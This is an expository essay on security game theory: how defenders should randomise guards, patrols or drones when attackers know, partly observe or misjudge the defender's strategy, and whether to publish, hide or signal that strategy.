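The defender's worst outcome is an attack on target 2 when it is unguarded, so the maximin strategy always guards target 2 and guarantees at least −2. The attacker gets at least 2 from target 1 and at most 1 from target 2, so they should attack target 1 whatever they believe about the guard. The maximin defender therefore gets −1, but would have got 0 by guarding target 1. Guarding target 2 helps only if the attacker acts against their own interests or the defender has misjudged the attacker's payoffs.

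This example also shows that an attacker can be wrong about the coverage without being willing to attack every target. Yin and colleagues say that RECON produces a maximin strategy when the attacker's observation error can be as large as 1. That is true in their random games, where any unguarded target is worth more to the attacker than any guarded one. It is false in Korzhyk and colleagues' example, because no belief about the coverage would make target 2 attractive to the attacker, so RECON would still guard target 1.

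A defender who trusts the payoffs but has no idea what the attacker believes could reasonably use this less extreme rule and plan only for attacks that make sense under some belief about the coverage. In the game with paired targets, this means covering the first pair every day, as if nobody were watching. The most cautious assumption about the attacker's knowledge then leads to the Nash strategy instead of the SSE. That strategy guarantees −2 but gives up the chance of 9.5, and few planners would accept that if they thought an attacker was likely to be watching.

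### What the drone experiments tested

Mutzari and colleagues tested the robustness of S2D2 by varying the payoffs, but they did not vary what the attacker knows. In the first test, the defender's estimates of the attacker's payoffs were wrong by 10% in six cities with values set by hand. S2D2 still beat a simple greedy defence in every city, by 41% on average. Without the errors, the average advantage was 34%, so small differences between these figures are probably noise.

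The second test used five cities with five drones on each side and changed the attacker's rewards by 0 to 100%, leaving the defender's penalties unchanged. The defender's results stayed fairly stable. However, the attacker came close to a best response to the defender's strategy throughout the experiments, which did not include an attacker with an out-of-date plan or a short tally.

The payoff tests are still indirect evidence, because an attacker who misjudges the coverage and one with unexpected payoffs can make the same choice. With equal coverage, each neighbourhood in the main experiments has a drone only one day in eight. If a drone stops an attack completely, an attacker who wrongly thinks a neighbourhood is unprotected overestimates its value by only about 14%, not much more than the errors in the first test. When protection is this thin, being wrong about where it is may not change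 the attacker's plans much. An attacker could make larger mistakes about how the drones react after the first strike.

Mutzari and colleagues' payoffs also limit how much a misinformed attacker can add to the expected damage. In the cities with random values, they set the defender's penalties by randomly perturbing the attacker's rewards, so the two sides broadly agree on which locations matter. This brings the game closer to zero-sum, which reduces the damage that misinformation can add. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the case that Mutzari and colleagues used to justify a general-sum model, in which one side cares about infrastructure and the other about civilians.

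Their theoretical guarantee is less cautious than their argument for full knowledge. They prove that S2D2 finds an approximate SSE if the city divides neatly enough into separate neighbourhoods. In their definition, the attacker may accept slightly less than the best available payoff, and chooses whichever of the acceptable attacks is best for the defender. Gan and colleagues assume the attacker chooses the one that is worst for the defender. In the game with paired targets, if the attacker may give up 0.2, the defender can raise $c$ to 0.6 under the favourable rule and expect 9.6, while under the robust rule it lowers $c$ to 0.4 and can count on 9.4. If the attacker then responds exactly optimally, the defender gets −2.4 with $c = 0.6$ and 9.4 with $c = 0.4$.

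## Attackers who see more than the mixed strategy

If overestimating the attacker is the safer mistake, the defender could also assume that the attacker knows where the guards are today. An insider who can copy the table of probabilities may well be able to copy the day's roster too. Yet under the standard model, the attacker knows the probabilities exactly but has no knowledge of the roster.

### Why the standard model stops at the probabilities

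The usual reason is that randomising would otherwise be pointless. Let $p_e$ be the probability of allocation $e$, and let $V(e)$ be the defender's payoff when the attacker sees $e$ and responds optimally. If the attacker sees every draw, the defender expects

$$\sum_e p_e V(e) \;\le\; \max_e V(e).$$

If the attacker responds to the current draw, the defender's expected payoff from randomising is an average of the payoffs from the individual allocations. That average can't exceed the largest of those payoffs, so the defender does at least as well by using the best single allocation every day. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* gives this argument and concludes that randomising can help only if the attacker responds to the distribution and not to the current draw.

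In Sinha and colleagues' four-target game, the best single allocation puts the two guards at targets 3 and 4. The attacker then attacks target 2, and the defender loses 2. The table compares the defender's loss under this plan with the loss under two mixed strategies. The last column gives the loss against an attacker who sees each day's allocation and can wait for a favourable one.

| Plan | Attacker knows only the probabilities | Attacker sees today's allocation | Attacker sees it and can wait |
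|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 0.50 | about 5 | 10 |
| Best maximin strategy | 0.71 | 2.55 | 3 |
| Guards always at 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The SSE does badly against an attacker who sees the draw. Target 4 is open one day in three, so a patient attacker waits for one of those days and attacks it, and the defender loses 10.

A defender who follows the cautious assumption to its conclusion should stop randomising. Keeping the guards at targets 3 and 4 limits the loss to 2, whatever the attacker knows. The SSE has the lower expected loss only if the chance that the attacker sees the draw is below about a third, or below about 16% if an attacker who sees the draw can also wait.

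A defender who chooses the SSE therefore assumes that the draw will stay secret. This is often reasonable, since each day's draw is useful to an attacker only that day, while the probabilities may stay in use for months. Cryptographers make a similar assumption when they assume that the enemy knows the cipher but not the key. But the defender's assumption is a judgement about what attackers can find out in time, and the general advice to overestimate attackers does not support it.

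### A glimpse of one target

An attacker who knows the mixed strategy might also see part of today's allocation, for instance by walking past one terminal on the way to another. Xu and colleagues model this for zero-sum games in which each guard can cover any single target. At most one target "leaks", meaning the attacker learns whether it is covered today before choosing where to strike. In one version, each target leaks with a known probability. In the other, the attacker picks a target to inspect, and the inspection succeeds with a known probability.

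The paper's example has two guards and four targets. At targets 1 and 2, the defender gets 1 if the attacked target is covered and −2 if it is not. At targets 3 and 4, the defender gets 2 if the attacked target is covered and −1 if it is not. Without leaks, the defender should cover the targets with probabilities 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which gives an expected payoff of 0 whichever target is attacked. Suppose the attacker always learns whether target 1 is covered. The table shows how often each of three strategies covers each pair of targets, and what the defender gets.

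| Pair guarded | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 18/27 | 10/27 | 15/27 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 4/27 | 6/27 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 4/27 | 6/27 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 4/27 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 4/27 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 9/27 | 1/27 | 0 |
| **Payoff without a leak** | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| **Payoff if target 1 leaks** | −1.33 | −0.89 | −0.33 |

A and B have the same coverage probabilities, so the choice between them makes no difference to an attacker who sees nothing today. But under A, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that the other guard is at target 2, and can safely strike target 3 or 4. Under B, the second guard could be at any of the other three targets, and the defender's expected payoff from an attack on any of them is −1/3. The defender loses 2 under either strategy when the attacker sees that target 1 is open.

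Strategy C is best if target 1 always leaks. It guards target 1 every day, so the attacker learns nothing by looking. But its payoff is −0.33 even on days without a leak, and B is better than C if target 1 leaks with probability below 3/8.

### Planning for leaks

To calculate the defender's payoff, the planner now needs the probability that each *pair* of targets is covered on the same day, as well as each target's own coverage probability. For a hundred targets, that adds 4,950 numbers. Only some sets of pair probabilities are achievable with a given number of guards, and Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best achievable set is NP-hard, although the same game without leaks is easy to solve. The problem is hard because it includes, as a special case, the known hard problem of choosing $k$ nodes in a network with as many links between them as possible. Here the nodes are targets, and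 a link joins two targets that the defender would like to cover together.

The problem becomes manageable if only a few targets can leak. The key step is to find the best single allocation for given weights on targets and pairs. The algorithm tries every way of guarding the leaky targets and, for each one, easily finds the best places for the remaining guards. Five leaky targets give at most 32 cases, but 20 can give about a million.

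An approach that needs less computation keeps the coverage probabilities from the game without leaks and makes the combinations of guarded targets less predictable. Comb sampling, the standard method for drawing allocations, tends to produce predictable combinations. It lays the targets end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its coverage probability. It then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and guards the targets at that point and at each whole unit beyond it. With the example's targets in numerical order, this produces only three pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4), so an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 can infer that target 4 is open.

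Xu and colleagues suggest either shuffling the targets before each draw or using the distribution with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability over allocations as evenly as the coverage probabilities allow. In the example, the highest-entropy distribution gives the defender about −0.91 if target 1 leaks, close to what strategy B gives. If nothing leaks, neither method leaves the defender worse off, because the coverage is unchanged. They also don't require an estimate of how likely each target is to leak, which Xu and colleagues otherwise expect experts to supply.

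These methods were tested on random games with 20 targets and 10 guards, and on payoffs from Los Angeles airport, which were treated as zero-sum. A leak from a single target sharply reduced the defender's payoff, especially when the attacker chose which target to inspect. The optimal strategy avoided about half of the loss in the random games and about a third with the airport payoffs. When only five targets could leak, it gave the defender almost the same payoff as with no leaks.

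Shuffling and maximum entropy were both nearly optimal when any target could leak. They took seconds, while the optimal method took about three minutes per random game. Shuffling is an easy improvement for a planner who worries about occasional glimpses, but it offers no protection against someone who has the whole roster.

### Two kinds of "Stackelberg" attacker

Researchers use the word "Stackelberg" both for an attacker who sees the probabilities and for one who sees the actual allocation. Kouam and Rass use it in the second sense. In their network game, reaching a node with a detector ends the attack. They compare three attackers, who differ in the risk of detection that they plan for at each node:

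- The perfectly informed attacker knows where the detectors are, so the risk is either 0 or 1.
- The blind attacker assumes the same risk everywhere. With one detector and four possible places, this is 1/4.
- The third attacker has their own estimate for each node, which the defender doesn't know.

The defender's task also changes. Against the perfectly informed attacker, the defender places detectors to make the best route as unpromising as possible. Against the blind attacker, it predicts the route and puts detectors there. Against the third attacker, it minimises the attacker's average success over the estimates the defender considers likely.

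In a small example, two short routes through nodes B and C each succeed with probability 0.80 if unguarded, and a longer route succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. A perfectly informed attacker can always take an unguarded short route, so it succeeds 80% of the time. A blind attacker also takes a short route, but the defender can block the attack completely if it can predict which one.

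Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, so their comparison leaves out the usual attacker in security games, who knows the defender's probabilities but not the placement drawn. If the defender tossed a fair coin to choose between B and C, and the attacker knew this but not the result, an attack would succeed with probability 0.40 on each short route and 0.35 on the long one. No other mixture is better for the defender. Hiding the result of the toss therefore halves the attacker's chance of success, from 0.80 to 0.40. A figure of 0.80 for "the Stackelberg case" overstates the danger from an attacker who knows only the probabilities.

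*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* distinguishes an attacker who sees which links the defender is monitoring from one who knows only the distribution. It shows that finding the best route is an ordinary shortest-path problem for the first attacker but NP-hard for the second, who has less information.

An attacker who must pass several guarded points can use the defender's full distribution, even without seeing today's draw, because monitoring at different points may be correlated. Suppose every route has two stages, with a choice of left or right at each. The defender monitors both left branches half the time and both right branches otherwise. Left–left and right–right each succeed half the time, while left–right and right–left always fail. An attacker who knew only that each branch is monitored half the time could not tell which routes were better.

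### Patrols that the attacker can watch

*Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2014), part of a line of research on patrols, describes the adversary in its subtitle as a "full-knowledge opponent". Xu and colleagues explain that in games of this kind, unlike their own, an attack takes time. The attacker may see exactly where the patrol is and still fail, because the patrol can arrive before the attack is finished.

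Suppose a robot patrols a ring of five posts, moving to a neighbouring post every minute, and a break-in takes three minutes. If the robot always goes clockwise, the attacker can wait until it has just left a post, break in there and finish a minute before it returns. If the robot instead tosses a coin at each post to decide which way to go, the attacker does best to choose one of the two posts farthest from it. The robot still reaches that post in time with probability 3/8.

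This attacker knows the patrol's probabilities and current position, but randomising still helps because the attacker doesn't know which moves the patrol will make after the break-in starts. In the standard security game, the attack is instantaneous, so an attacker who sees today's allocation faces no further uncertainty.

Here too, a fixed patrol sometimes works better than a random one. If the break-in took four minutes, the fixed clockwise circuit would catch every attacker, while choosing the route by coin toss would let some escape. Xu and colleagues describe the main challenge in patrolling games as keeping the time between visits to each target as short as possible.

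### Attackers who change course

An attacker can also learn from what happens during the attack. *How Deep Is Your Defense-in-Depth?*, by Ling, Černý and colleagues, studies a computer network with several parallel routes to the same target, each protected by a series of controls such as firewalls and password checks. A control may become harder to pass after a failed attempt. The defender divides a fixed total delay among the controls. The attacker knows the delays and the chances of success, sees the result of each attempt and can switch routes at any time. The attacker's payoff is $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time taken to reach the target and $\lambda$ measures impatience.

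In one example, the first attempt on route A succeeds with probability 0.8 and a second attempt on it with probability 0.6, while the first attempt on route B succeeds with probability 0.7. The attacker should start with route A and switch to route B if the attempt fails. This gives a 94% chance of success within two attempts, compared with 92% for staying on route A.

Planning against such an attacker could mean considering every combination of route states, and eight routes with 15 possible states each have more than two billion combinations. Ling and colleagues avoid this by using a classic result about choosing between uncertain options, which assigns each route a score called the Gittins index. The attacker's best policy is always to try the route with the highest score. Because each score depends only on that route's state, only 120 scores are needed.

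They then measured what a defender loses by planning for a simpler, greedy attacker, who always tries the control with the best immediate prospects. Such an attacker may waste time on routes with an easy first control and an impassable second one. A defender who plans for this puts most of the delay on those routes and very little on the route that leads to the target.

In one set of simulations with eight routes, a defender who planned for a greedy attacker expected the attacker to get 0.16, but an optimal attacker got 0.89. Planning for the optimal attacker would have held that payoff to 0.49. Across all the settings tested, planning for the greedy attacker instead multiplied the optimal attacker's payoff by 1.2 to about 2.6.

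The game is zero-sum, so assuming the stronger attacker is the cautious choice. The defender also has no random draw to keep secret, because one fixed set of delays is at least as good as any mixture. Ling and colleagues note that the minimax theorem applies, which implies that these delays would still be an equilibrium choice if the attacker couldn't see them. In this game, the defender needs an accurate model of the attacker's ability to adapt.

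### Drones that the attacker cannot see

The attackers in Mutzari and colleagues' drone game know the defender's mixed strategy but not where the defender's drones are, and they cannot change their planned paths. An attacking drone detects a defending drone only by meeting it, which destroys the attacking drone. No information about the encounter reaches the other attacking drones.

Mutzari and colleagues justify this by noting that drones are hard to track because they can be small, quiet and fast. They mention an analysis of eight months of drone flights over The Hague that may have missed some flights. But they consider it reasonable that the defender can track an attacking drone after its first strike, since the defender can install sensors in its own city.

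They concede that real attackers would probably see part of what is happening and adapt, and that an attacker who knew the defending drones' positions would be expected to do more damage. They suggest that defenders should work harder to keep the positions secret if that damage is a serious concern.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't fit well with their warning against relying on limits to the attacker's capabilities, because not knowing the drones' positions is such a limit.

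Some of the suggested ways of learning the strategy, such as running S2D2 or questioning the manufacturer's staff or a former developer, may show an attacker how the drones behave but would not show where they currently are.

A captured drone is a less clear-cut case. Its position on the day of capture no longer matters if that was weeks ago, but an attacker who captured it today also knows that its neighbourhood has lost its defender. Xu and colleagues study this kind of leak.

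A cyber attack could reveal more than the mixed strategy. During a drone attack, the defending drones need to know where the attacking drones were last seen and which targets are gone, so they probably depend on a live communication system. An intruder in that system might also be able to read the defending drones' positions.

The assumption that an attacker knows only the mixed strategy is hardest to defend when the attacker learns it through surveillance. An attacker can learn how the defender divides its drones between neighbourhoods only by seeing, day after day, which neighbourhoods have drones, and could look again on the day of the attack. To remain ignorant of that day's deployment, the attacker would have to receive the sightings too late to use them, or fix the flight paths before the defender makes its draw. Similarly, anyone able to count an airport's checkpoints for a month can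 also see where they are on the morning of an attack.

How much an attacker gains from seeing the drones' positions just before attacking depends on how unevenly the defender spreads them. If the defender spreads four drones with equal probability over 32 equally valuable neighbourhoods, an attacker who sees the positions would do only about 14% more damage on average than one who knows only the mixed strategy, even if a drone always stops an attack completely.

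The difference is larger if the defender concentrates on valuable places. Suppose a government district is worth 10 to the attacker and is defended by a drone on 60% of days, while an undefended suburb is worth 4. An attacker with one drone who knows only the probabilities expects 4 from striking either. An attacker who can also see whether the district is defended today strikes it if it isn't and the suburb if it is, for an average of 6.4. If that attacker can also wait for a day when the district is undefended, they get 10.

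## Whether the defender should publish or hide the strategy

A defender can influence what the attacker knows. An airport, for example, could publish its coverage probabilities on its website and keep only the daily draw secret. The full-knowledge assumption would then hold for any attacker who read and believed the notice. A defender who uses the SSE already plans for such an attacker, so the plan does not depend on keeping the probabilities secret.

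### What publishing can gain

In the game with paired targets, the defender's expected payoff is 9.5 if the attacker knows that the guard spends half the time at the first pair, but −2.5 if the attacker expects the guard there every day. The defender could correct that mistaken belief by publishing one sentence. Publishing the strategy would also show attackers the slight shifts in coverage that break ties, which surveillance is too slow to reveal.

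Publishing can also deter attacks. With the airport payoffs from Jain and colleagues, an attack on a terminal pays only if the police cover it on fewer than 75% of days. Suppose they cover it on 76% of days and the attacker stays at home unless an attack pays. An attacker who knows the true figure will stay at home, but one who relies on a 20-day tally will count 14 or fewer guarded days about a third of the time and wrongly conclude that an attack pays. That mistake hurts both sides, with an expected payoff of −0.4 for the attacker and −1 for the defender.

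In a zero-sum game, the attacker's mistakes can only help the defender, so the defender has no reason to correct them by publishing the strategy. Publishing also lets attackers skip some of the surveillance that might have got them caught, though most would probably still want to look at a target before striking.

### Why an attacker should believe it

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with the idea that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. A strategy posted on a website is easy to read, but the police can still depart from it.

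In the game with paired targets, attackers who believe the notice strike target 1, so the defender could gain half a point by secretly keeping the guard at the first pair every day. Attackers who recognize this incentive will expect the guard there and strike target 2. This is Conitzer's objection to bare announcements, applied to a security game.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in games with the SSAS property, the defender's SSE strategy is also a Nash strategy. The defender can therefore safely follow an announced SSE strategy even if nobody believes the announcement. But the defender can still be tempted to deviate, because the strategy is a best response to the Nash mix of attacks, not to attackers who believe the announcement and all go to the same target. The theorem therefore gives attackers no proof that the defender will follow the announced strategy.

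A defender who faces many attackers has a reputation to protect. With the paired targets, cheating gains 0.5 per attack while it goes unnoticed. Once attackers stop believing the notice, the defender's payoff falls from 9.5 to −2. This loss of 11.5 on a single attack cancels the gain from 23 attacks before exposure.

Attackers can also check a published figure more easily than they can estimate an unknown one. If the notice says that the guard is at the first pair on half of all days, and an attacker finds the guard there on all five visits, the notice is probably false, because a true one would produce that result only 3% of the time. Small lies are much harder to catch, since telling 60% from 50% takes about 265 daily visits if the attacker accepts a 5% risk of error either way. Yet 60% would be enough to make target 2 the better choice.

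The defender could make cheating harder by letting a machine draw the schedule and an outside inspector audit it. It could also publish each roster after it expires. Provided attackers trusted the rosters, the defender could then build a reputation for how it staffs hidden posts, which it ordinarily cannot do because outsiders never see those posts.

### Bagwell's objection

Even an irreversible commitment may be worth little if the other side sees it imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that slight noise in the observation is enough to eliminate the first mover's advantage. His example has two firms, each choosing between its output in the Stackelberg solution (S) and its output in the Cournot solution (C), which is the equilibrium when both firms move at once. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with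 the leader's first:

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower plays, the leader earns 1 more from C than from S. If the firms move simultaneously, the leader plays C, the follower answers with C, and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before moving, it matches it, so the leader commits to S and gets 5.

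If the follower instead receives a signal that is right 99% of the time, the leader can no longer play S for certain in equilibrium. A follower who is sure that the leader played S will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway, so the leader could switch to C and get 6. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, the leader plays C and the follower ignores the signal and also plays C, which gives the leader 4 rather than 5.

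### The equilibrium that survives

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which the players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a wrong signal. In this equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$. A follower who gets the signal S plays S. A signal of C could be a true report of a leader who played C, or a false report of one who played S, and the two are equally likely because

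$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon).$$

At even odds, the follower expects 2.5 from either reply, so it can randomise. It plays S with probability $(1-4\varepsilon)/(2-4\varepsilon)$, which makes the leader indifferent between S and C.

| Signal is right | Leader plays S | Follower answers a signal of C with S | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | Never | 5 |
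| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | Never | 4.5 |

The leader cheats just often enough to give the follower a reason to take a bad signal seriously. Turocy's calculations show that such an equilibrium exists if the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

With 99% accuracy there are three equilibria, worth 4, 4.01 and 4.99 to the leader, and game theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the best one for the leader. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied how populations of players might learn the game. Under most of their learning rules, play can settle at the equilibrium where the leader has no advantage. In one family of rules, players usually move to better strategies but occasionally experiment at random. If experiments are rare enough,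 the leader's advantage almost always disappears once the population exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise level. With 1% noise, that is 100 players.

Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students in Berlin, 40 at each of three noise levels. The students played a similar game for money over five rounds, always in the same role and never against the same opponent twice. Leaders hid their choice in an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the correct signal on the outside. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10% noise.

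| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who chose S in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 70% |
| 1% | 65% | 95% |
| 10% | 35% | 70% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 27% | 82% |

With 10% noise, most leaders began by playing C, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but with experience they moved towards commitment, apparently because followers treated the signal as accurate. Across the noisy sessions, followers who saw a signal of S answered with C in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this. Too few followers saw a signal of C to show whether they randomised as the mixed equilibrium requires.

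A defender would want an attacker to share the students' habit of counting guards and acting on the count, because the defender can steer such an attacker but not one who has already decided what the defender must be doing.

### When the commitment is itself random

The defender in a security game commits to a probability, so each mixed strategy counts as a single action in Bagwell's argument. Suppose that, in the game with paired targets, the defender sets the coverage of the first pair, $c$, to 0.49, the usual slight shift that makes target 1 strictly better for the attacker. An attacker who is certain of this will go to target 1 whatever their tally of sightings shows, and will attribute any unexpected sightings to chance. The defender can then gain by keeping the guard at the first pair every day, and so has no reason to keep to 0.49.

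At exactly 0.5 it need not. Huck and Müller note that Bagwell's result holds when the follower always has just one best response, whereas here the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2. An indifferent attacker can react to evidence without giving anything up. Suppose the attacker watches for a single day before striking. They attack target 1 unless they saw the guard at the first pair, in which case they choose target 2 one time in twelve. An attack on target 2 is 12 points worse for the defender than one on target 1, so the defender expects

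$$9 + c - 12 \times \frac{c}{12} = 9$$

whatever $c$ it chooses. It has no reason to depart from 0.5, and at 0.5 the attacker has no reason to depart from the rule. One day of watching can therefore support a payoff of 9, compared with −2 in the Nash equilibrium when nobody watches. Five days can support 9.4, if the attacker considers target 2 only after seeing the guard at the first pair every time, and then chooses it 4 times in 15.

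The weakness of this equilibrium is that an indifferent attacker has no particular reason to follow such a rule. The outcome worth −2 is also an equilibrium. Noise therefore doesn't have to destroy the value of committing to a mixed strategy, but theory alone can't guarantee that the defender will keep it. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that with small noise some equilibrium stays close to an outcome of the noiseless game, but only for generic payoffs, which rule out coincidences such as exact ties. This result is of limited help here because an optimal mixed commitment usually creates such a tie on purpose.

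Publishing the strategy removes nearly all the noise from reading it, but checking that the defender follows it still takes time and may be dangerous. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, commitment loses all its value if observing the leader lowers the follower's payoff even slightly. An attacker who is sure of what they would see has no reason to look, and a defender who knows that nobody is looking need not follow the published strategy. The same paper finds that the value returns if the players are less than fully rational. It can also return if the follower chooses how closely to look. For leader-follower contests of this kind, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

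### Facts that only the defender knows

Police forces use plain-clothes officers and unmarked cars, which is odd if the best commitment to a mixed strategy never hurts the defender. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) explains this by dropping the assumption that the attacker knows how many guards there are.

In their example, a police station protects three districts, A, B and C. It has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the rest. If the attacker strikes an unguarded district, the attacker gains and the police lose 12 in A or B, or 2 in C. An attack on a guarded district is worth 0 to both. Suppose first that the police reveal how many units they have, and that the attacker knows the probability that each district is guarded with that number of units. With one unit, the police cover A and B half the time each,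 and their expected payoff is −6. With two, they cover A and B seven eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and their expected payoff is −1.5.

Now suppose the second unit is always in plain clothes. The police can put both units in A and B on two-unit days and leave C open. The attacker would prefer to strike C on those days but can't tell which they are. On average A and B are covered three quarters of the time, so the attacker expects 3 from either and 2 from C. The police now lose nothing on two-unit days and still expect −6 on the others, which improves their average from −3.75 to −3. They don't have to deceive the attacker about the odds, because the attacker already knows that the second unit may be there.

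The police can publish the probabilities and still hide the second unit, as long as they treat the number of units as part of the secret draw. They could announce that they cover A and B on 75% of days and never cover C, and the attacker would make the same choice.

A small change in the payoffs reverses the result. If catching an attacker in C is worth 8 to the police, revealing both units gives them a payoff of 0.5 on two-unit days, because the attacker is indifferent between the districts and breaks the tie by going to C. Hiding the second unit still gives them 0.

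Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games secrecy is never worse for the defender than open commitment, whatever the number of guards. An attacker who can't tell a strong defence from a weak one can't respond optimally to each. But if the possible numbers of guards are similar enough that the attacker would consider the same targets in every case, there is an equilibrium in which secrecy does no better than commitment. They also tested random games with 20 targets and between one and eight guards, in which the defender's payoffs were a weighted average of random numbers and the negative of the attacker's payoffs. Secrecy did better on average only when the weight on the negated payoffs was above about 93%.

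They argue that this explains secrecy in practice because, in their view, most security problems are close to zero-sum. However, the argument requires games to be very close to zero-sum, and the payoffs used at Los Angeles airport are general-sum. The comparison in the random games also assumes an ideal form of openness, in which attackers know the probabilities exactly.

In Guo and colleagues' model, the defender can hide guards but can't pretend to have more than it has. In Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier's 2011 model, which Guo and colleagues consider the closest to their own, deception is a signal that misleads the attacker about what kind of defender they face, while the true defence stays hidden. Secrecy can help the defender in both models because the defender has private information.

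The defender's private information may be about the targets. Suppose a museum keeps a painting worth 10 in one of two identical buildings and a print worth 1 in the other, and a thief doesn't know which is which. The museum has one guard, and the thief gains what the museum loses. If the museum publishes the coverage of each building, the thief can work out from the figures which building holds the painting. The museum's best strategy is then to guard the painting ten days in eleven, so the thief expects 0.91 from either building. If the museum publishes nothing and always guards the painting, the thief has to pick a building at random and expects 0.5. The museum could safely announce that it always guards the painting, as long as it didn't say where the painting was.

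### Revealing part of the draw

A defender can also publish the probabilities and then release selected information about each day's draw. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studies a leader who commits to both a mixed strategy and a rule for sending signals.

Sending signals gains the defender nothing against a single kind of attacker. After each signal, the attacker has some belief about the day's allocation, and the defender could have committed to a mixed strategy with those probabilities from the start. The defender's average payoff across the signals can't exceed the payoff from the best such commitment. Signals don't help in zero-sum games either, because any information that helps the attacker hurts the defender.

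Signals can help when there are several kinds of follower and the leader can tell each one something different. Xu and colleagues suggest a rail network that makes separate announcements at each station. Their worked example concerns a firm trying to keep a start-up out of its market, but the same numbers fit a metro with one inspection team and two lines. Suppose 55% of potential fare evaders use line 1 and buy a ticket only if the chance of an inspection is at least two thirds. The other 45% use line 2 and buy a ticket if the chance is at least half. The team can't satisfy both conditions, so without signals the operator does best to concentrate on line 1, and 55% of all potential evaders pay.

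With signals, the team can spend half its days on each line. Passengers on line 2 hear nothing, face a 50% risk and pay. Passengers on line 1 hear a warning on every day when the team is there, and on half of the days when it isn't. A warning therefore means a two-thirds chance of inspection, which is just enough to make them pay, and they hear one on 75% of days. Overall, the operator gets a fare from about 86% of the passengers. (Xu and colleagues give 87.5%, which would be right if the two groups were equally large.)

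If passengers could listen to either line's announcements, those on line 2 would prefer line 1's, which are more informative. Xu and colleagues construct another scheme in which nobody gains by listening to the other line's announcements, and about 78% of the passengers would pay.

The operator will be tempted to issue a warning every day. If it did, a warning would mean only a 50% risk, and passengers on line 1 would learn to ignore it. Xu and colleagues rely on repeated play to keep the leader honest, because followers can learn how its signals relate to its actions and the leader wants to stay credible. Commuters who hear the announcements twice a day could learn that relationship quickly.
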